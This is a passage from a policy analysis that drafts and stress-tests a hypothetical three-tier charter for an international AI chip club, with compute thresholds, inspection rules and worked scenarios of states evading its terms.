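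Neither answer gives poorer states control over the chip supply, and the suppliers will keep a veto in practice whatever the charter provides. Poorer states could still have real votes on matters that don't require a supplier's consent, such as how to divide the shared computing and which applicants receive help. The founders should also publish how many states have applied for each tier, how many have moved up and how long they waited. If no state outside the original allies had reached the top tier after ten years, the critics would have good evidence that the criteria kept other states out in practice.

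## Drafting a three-tier charter and testing it

The charter below is an example for an imaginary club of 12 states. States A, B, C and D supply chips. A makes half of the club's output, B and C make a fifth each, and D makes a tenth. E, F and G host large data centres, and H to L mainly use computing that other states provide.

The club opens on 1 January 2028 with 11 members. The four suppliers, host E and user H start in the top tier. F, I and J start in the second tier, and K and L start in the third. G applies the next day.

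### The charter

| | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Two years in the second tier, a visit by experts, and a vote within 90 days | A law to license AI developers, a register of large sites, a resale ban, and an office that answers members' questions | A resale ban and an office that answers questions |
| Benefits | The right to buy chips | Rented computing and hosted models | A smaller amount of both |
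| Safety duties | All duties of the state's role, plus pausing any training run that inspectors question | All duties of the state's role | Incident reports and no resale; the state must move up before it opens a large site |
| Checks | Chip registry, location checks, short-notice inspections, continuous auditing of the largest clusters | Providers' usage records, and inspection of registered sites | Providers' usage records |
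| Vote | Control list, penalties, amendments, promotions to the top tier | Control list, penalties, amendments, division of rented computing | The same as the second tier |
| Penalty | Loss of a deposit and demotion | Demotion, or suspension of services | Suspension of services |

Every member has one vote on the control list, penalties and amendments, because every member has to enforce the results. These votes require the majorities proposed earlier, including the consent of three of the four suppliers for a change to the list. A promotion needs two-thirds of the top-tier votes cast.

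This charter gives founders 365 days to pass the same expert visit as newcomers, so that they can't write strict tests for others and skip them themselves. A founder that fails moves to the second tier. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies the same period to meet some of its data-centre requirements, according to a set of answers from BIS, the US export control bureau (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Second-tier membership lasts three years and renews after a clean audit.

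### Where the numbers come from

About half of the numbers come from American export rules, laws on frontier AI, or MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft treaty describes its own figures as guesses that need more study, so even the borrowed numbers may be untested. "Chosen" marks the numbers invented for this example.

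| Provision | Number | Origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier chip purchases | 5.06 billion TPP in 2028 (320,000 H100s), then 2.5 times as much each year | AI Diffusion Rule for the start; world growth for the increase | Keeps a member's share of new capacity steady |
| Second-tier rented computing | 37 per cent of that | Chosen | A low offer is easier to raise than a high one is to cut |
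| Third-tier rented computing | 10 per cent | Chosen | More would tempt second-tier members to move down |
| Small orders outside the allocations | 26.9 million TPP per buyer a year | AI Diffusion Rule | Spares most buyers the paperwork |
| Shipments that other suppliers may question | 253 million TPP, with 18 days to object | AI Diffusion Rule; CoCom | Enough chips for a large training cluster |
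| Site register, and the limit on renting to barred customers | 12 million TPP | US rule of November 2026 | One count serves both purposes |
| Training runs to report | 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ of further training on an existing model | EU AI Act; one-tenth ratio from the MIRI draft | Gives inspectors time before a run needs a licence |
| Training runs to license | 10²⁶ operations | Common legal threshold in 2024 | Confines licensing to a few developers |
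| Register of sites | Due in 120 days, updated every 90 | MIRI draft | A fresh count before each quarterly delivery |
| Questions and inspections | Answers in 5 days, access in 24 hours, at most 20 inspections a year | MIRI draft | A large run can finish within weeks |
| Supplier's notice of a new restriction | 90 days | Chosen | Protects one quarterly delivery |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | MIRI draft | Time for a final inspection |
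| Probation | Two years, with one extension of a year | Chosen | Covers two yearly audits |
| Demotion | 60 days after an undisputed breach; at least three years if deliberate | Chosen | Time to correct a mistake, and a real loss for a cheat |
| Top-tier deposit | $1 billion | Chosen | About a tenth of the price of a first-year allocation |

The starting allocation averages 320,000 chips a year per member state. Each member gets half of that average as a flat share, and population determines the rest. The figure comes from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), which gave it as the most that one approved national company could buy over two years. According to the same fact sheet, the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fall below the small-order limit, which is a good reason to keep that exemption.

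The allocations rise every January, but the two training thresholds stay fixed. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 2030 could match one of about 9 × 10²⁵ in 2028, so raising the thresholds would exempt increasingly dangerous models. The drawback of fixed thresholds is that more developers will need licences each year. Belfield, however, expected governments to raise such thresholds over time so that they would cover only a few systems. The members should review this choice every year.

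The register's quarterly updates are more frequent than those under the US Diffusion Rule, whose exception for firms that make or store chips calls for updated counts at least every six months (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The register also covers sites as small as about 760 H100s, where honest declarations matter a great deal because undeclared sites may be hard to detect. According to the MIRI draft, intelligence services can probably find a site of 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could find one of 1,000.

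The three-year demotion deters cheating only if the club is likely enough to detect it. In the earlier compliance example, a member gained 4 units a year by cheating and valued full access at 2 a year. If demoted to 37 per cent of access for three years, it would lose about 3.8 units, and forfeiting a deposit worth 4 would bring the penalty to 7.8. The club would then need a 51 per cent chance of catching the breach each year. Inspections with a 25 per cent chance, location checks with 20 per cent and usage records with 20 per cent would together give 52 per cent, if they work independently. That is barely enough, and dropping any one check would make cheating worthwhile.

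### A host's route to the top tier

G has 60,000 H100s at two sites when it applies. It also has an old contract for 40,000 more, with the last delivery due in December 2028. It lists the contract in its application, and the supplier may complete the order, but the new chips go on the register like the others.

| Date | Step | Computing that G may add, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2028 | G applies and submits its laws and register | 40,000 from the old contract |
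| 1 April 2028 | G enters the second tier, after 60 days of staff checks and 30 days in which members could vote to stop it | 88,800 rented by the end of the year |
| 2029 | First full year in the second tier | 296,000 rented |
| 31 December 2029 | Technical experts publish their report on G | – |
| 31 March 2030 | The top tier votes, five to one in favour | 185,000 rented in the first quarter |
| 1 April 2030 | G pays its deposit and enters the top tier | 1.5 million bought by the end of the year |

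The last figure is three-quarters of the 2030 allocation of 2 million. The suppliers deliver it in three batches of 500,000, probably as a smaller number of faster chips. Each batch would need about 625 megawatts at the power draw of an H100 cluster, or less with newer chips. Before each delivery, G has to prove that it has the electricity and that its last register update was accurate.

In October 2028, during G's probation, inspectors check 300 serial numbers and cannot find two of the chips. G replies within five days that both are broken and at a repair shop, and the inspectors see them there. The charter follows the MIRI draft in counting a broken chip as working until somebody certifies its destruction, because otherwise "broken" chips could be repaired and resold.

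The other problem is ownership at G's larger site, where one company owns the building, another owns the chips, and a third decides who can log in. BIS expected this arrangement when it designed its approvals for companies, which required the chips' owner to apply, name the other firms and, if asked, get written assurances from them. G adopts the same rule in 2029, after inspectors ask who screens the tenants and get three different answers.

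If G had failed the visit, the club could have extended its probation once, to 31 March 2031.

### When the leading supplier changes its policy

In January 2029, a new government in A decides to stop chip exports to E. E's allocation that year is 800,000 H100s, and A supplies half of it, so E stands to lose 400,000. Deliveries continue at the usual rate during the 90-day notice period, so E still receives about 99,000 chips. If A claims an emergency, it can stop at once, but only for 30 days unless the other members agree to a longer period.

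American practice suggests two ways A could get around a clause like this. A could reinterpret an old rule instead of issuing a new one, or claim that past deals were illegal. The US export control bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrowed that position with immediate effect for new shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, it also contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal. The notice period should therefore apply to anything that reduces deliveries, whatever its legal form, and the charter should forbid penalties for conduct that was lawful at the time.

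A could also act through an agency that never made the promise, just as the Treasury and the National Security Council were behind the Commerce Department's November rule. Only a law that binds A's whole government would cover this.

The charter fails if A ignores it. B, C and D would have to double their deliveries to E to make up the loss, and their chips may contain technology that A controls. The members could keep a reserve of computing, which would not bring A back but would give E time to find another supplier. When the club opens, covering A's share for E and H for six months would take 160,000 H100s, which would cost $4.8 billion at $30,000 each. Renting the reserve out on short contracts would recover some of that cost, but the reserve would have to grow with the allocations.

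### When a host sells computing to a barred customer

A company in E rents 15 million TPP to an intermediary, whose owner turns out to be a barred firm. Usage records show signs of a breach. E has five days to explain and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request. All suppliers stop selling to the company as soon as it fails to account for its customers. If the breach is proved, the company pays at least three times the value of the contract, so even with a one-in-three chance of being fined, its expected fine is at least as large as its revenue. E stays in the top tier as long as it investigates honestly.

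Megaspeed is suspected of something similar, as McQue reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). A charter that banned resale but not rental would leave the same gap that American rules had until November 2026.

The barred firm can still get around the limit by splitting its rentals. If it rents 10 million TPP from each of four unrelated companies, none of them crosses the threshold, but together they supply 40 million TPP, or about 2,500 H100s. The firm could run thousands of copies of a finished model with that much compute.

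To close the gap, the club would have to count by customer. Every provider would tell a national office about any customer that rents more than 1.2 million TPP (about 76 H100s), and the office would add up the totals for each parent company. If E had 2,000 such customers and each took two days to check, it would need about 18 full-time staff. A rich host could afford the salaries. The greater burden would fall on ordinary firms and university groups, which would have to disclose who owns them and how much computing they use.

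### When a member blocks a rival's candidate

Suppose that E and G have a border dispute, and E does not want G in the top tier. The charter bars E from voting on G because of the dispute, but E still needs only two allies to block G. If all six top-tier members vote, G needs four votes, so E and two allies can block it. If E has to sit out, five members vote and two-thirds of five rounds up to four, so the two allies can block G on their own.

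The charter does prevent a veto by a single state. Under this rule, Italy alone could not have kept India out of the missile regime. The deadline also forces an answer, and members that stay silent are not counted.

A simple majority would solve the problem with the vote count, since E would then need the support of three of the five voting members. The drawback is that a state could enter the top tier over the objections of the other two, who might respond by sharing less safety information. An independent panel that strikes out objections made without evidence would be more precise, but it would give the club's staff a say over membership that A may never accept. The simple majority is the better fix for a club of this size.

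### When an outside supplier offers chips nearly as good

No clause in the charter can stop a member from leaving if it can buy good enough chips elsewhere without any duties. In the earlier worked example, a keen member valued full access at 9 and its duties were a net burden of 7, so it gained 2 by belonging. It would leave once duty-free chips from outside gave it more than 2/9, or about 22 per cent, of the value of full access.

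Limited outside supply gives the club some protection against members leaving. A supplier with 300,000 H100s' worth of chips to export in 2028 could not fully replace the allocation of even one top-tier member. The first few states to leave would get good terms, but no chips would be left for those that followed.

Once the outsider can supply everybody, the club has to require less of its members. Suppose the outsider's chips are worth three-quarters as much to the keen member as the club's. If the club cuts duties to the lighter set, which has a net cost of 2, the member gains 7 by staying and 6.75 by leaving, so it stays. But each such state now contributes 1 unit of safety to every other state instead of 3. States that value access at 5 would leave even with the lighter duties.

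The remaining option is to admit the new supplier. It would want a supplier's vote, so the members would have to weigh the value of binding it to safety duties against the risk of adding another potential veto. They should start negotiating while the new supplier's chips are still scarce, because once members begin to leave, it will have little reason to accept any duties.

### When a top-tier member hides a training run

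Supplier B starts an unreported run on 100,000 H100s at a registered site. The run passes the reporting threshold in about three days and would reach the licensing threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29. If auditors monitor the site continuously, they can raise the alarm on the first day. B then has five days to explain and one more to admit inspectors, who arrive when the run is about a quarter of the way to the licensing threshold, so the club can still demand a pause. Without continuous auditing, the club would probably learn of the run after it had finished.

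Secrecy is the obstacle to continuous auditing, which would not cost much. The MIRI draft notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Placing five auditors at each of 40 large sites, enough to cover every shift, would take 200 people and cost perhaps $60 million a year.

As a weaker substitute, the club could require slow network cables in any cluster that its owner declares for running models only, and audit only the others. This relies on the fact that, with the training methods of 2025, chips needed much faster connections to train a model than to run one. New training methods could make the restriction useless, and operators would lose the freedom to switch chips between the two uses as demand changes.

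B might escape notice by moving the run to a secret site with fewer than 10,000 H100s, but the run would then take at least 29 days to reach the reporting threshold and more than nine months to reach the licensing threshold.

The penalty is the weakest part of the charter. B loses its deposit and its vote on promotions, but it makes its own chips and does not need an allocation. The other suppliers could refuse to sell B parts and machines, but B makes a fifth of the club's chips, so every buyer could lose up to a fifth of its deliveries. Members might accept this once, but almost certainly not against A, which makes half the chips. The club can therefore monitor A but has no credible way to punish it.

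### A single tier or a set of separate deals

With a single tier, all members would have the same benefits and full duties. As in the earlier two-tier calculation, this is the better design when chips are plentiful. It also suits a club that is concerned with only a few states. If A, B and E were the only members able to train frontier models, an agreement among the three could be ready years before a charter for 12. But chips are still scarce in the 2028 conditions assumed here, so a single tier would probably lose F and most of the users.

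Separate deals can be fitted to each buyer. G might want chips and security advice while K wants subsidised rentals, and neither would pay for things it doesn't need. But four suppliers and eight buyers make 32 possible agreements, and one change to the control list could mean amending all of them. Buyers would also use rival offers to bargain for looser terms, and the supplier with the least strict terms would win the sale.

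Separate deals would work better than the charter in a market with one dominant supplier, because nobody could undercut that supplier and it would need only eight agreements. They are also faster and can include a state that the other members would never admit. A could start with such deals in 2027 and write the charter's thresholds into each one, so that its partners could later join the club without changing their laws again. The danger is that buyers with a good private deal would have no reason to join.

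### Signs that the charter is failing

The trigger points below are also illustrative. A designer should settle them before the club opens, when nobody knows which members they will count against.

Some requests for exemptions are normal in the first year. Members should worry when exempt deliveries exceed a tenth of all allocated chips, or when a supplier asks to extend an old contract. A request from a supplier matters more than one from a user, because it usually means a sale is at stake.

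Applications to join the second tier should take 90 days. If two applicants in a row need the extra year of probation, either the criteria are unclear or the club has too few inspectors. If applications stop, the benefits are probably too small.

**Unused allocations.** In January 2025, BIS published a dashboard comparing the chips it had licensed for each country with that country's allocation. The club should publish the same figures every quarter and investigate any member that uses less than 70 per cent of its allocation for two quarters. The member may only be waiting for a power line, but if its registered computing grows faster than its purchases from the club, it is buying chips from somebody else.

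**Outdated lists.** Members should decide whether to control a new chip within six months of its going on sale. National controls that go beyond the common list are a bad sign, because governments adopt them when they have given up on a vote. Members can also use the register to tell when a threshold has stopped working. If many new sites have 11 million TPP and hardly any have 13 million, owners are building to stay just under the limit, and members should start counting by owner instead of by site.
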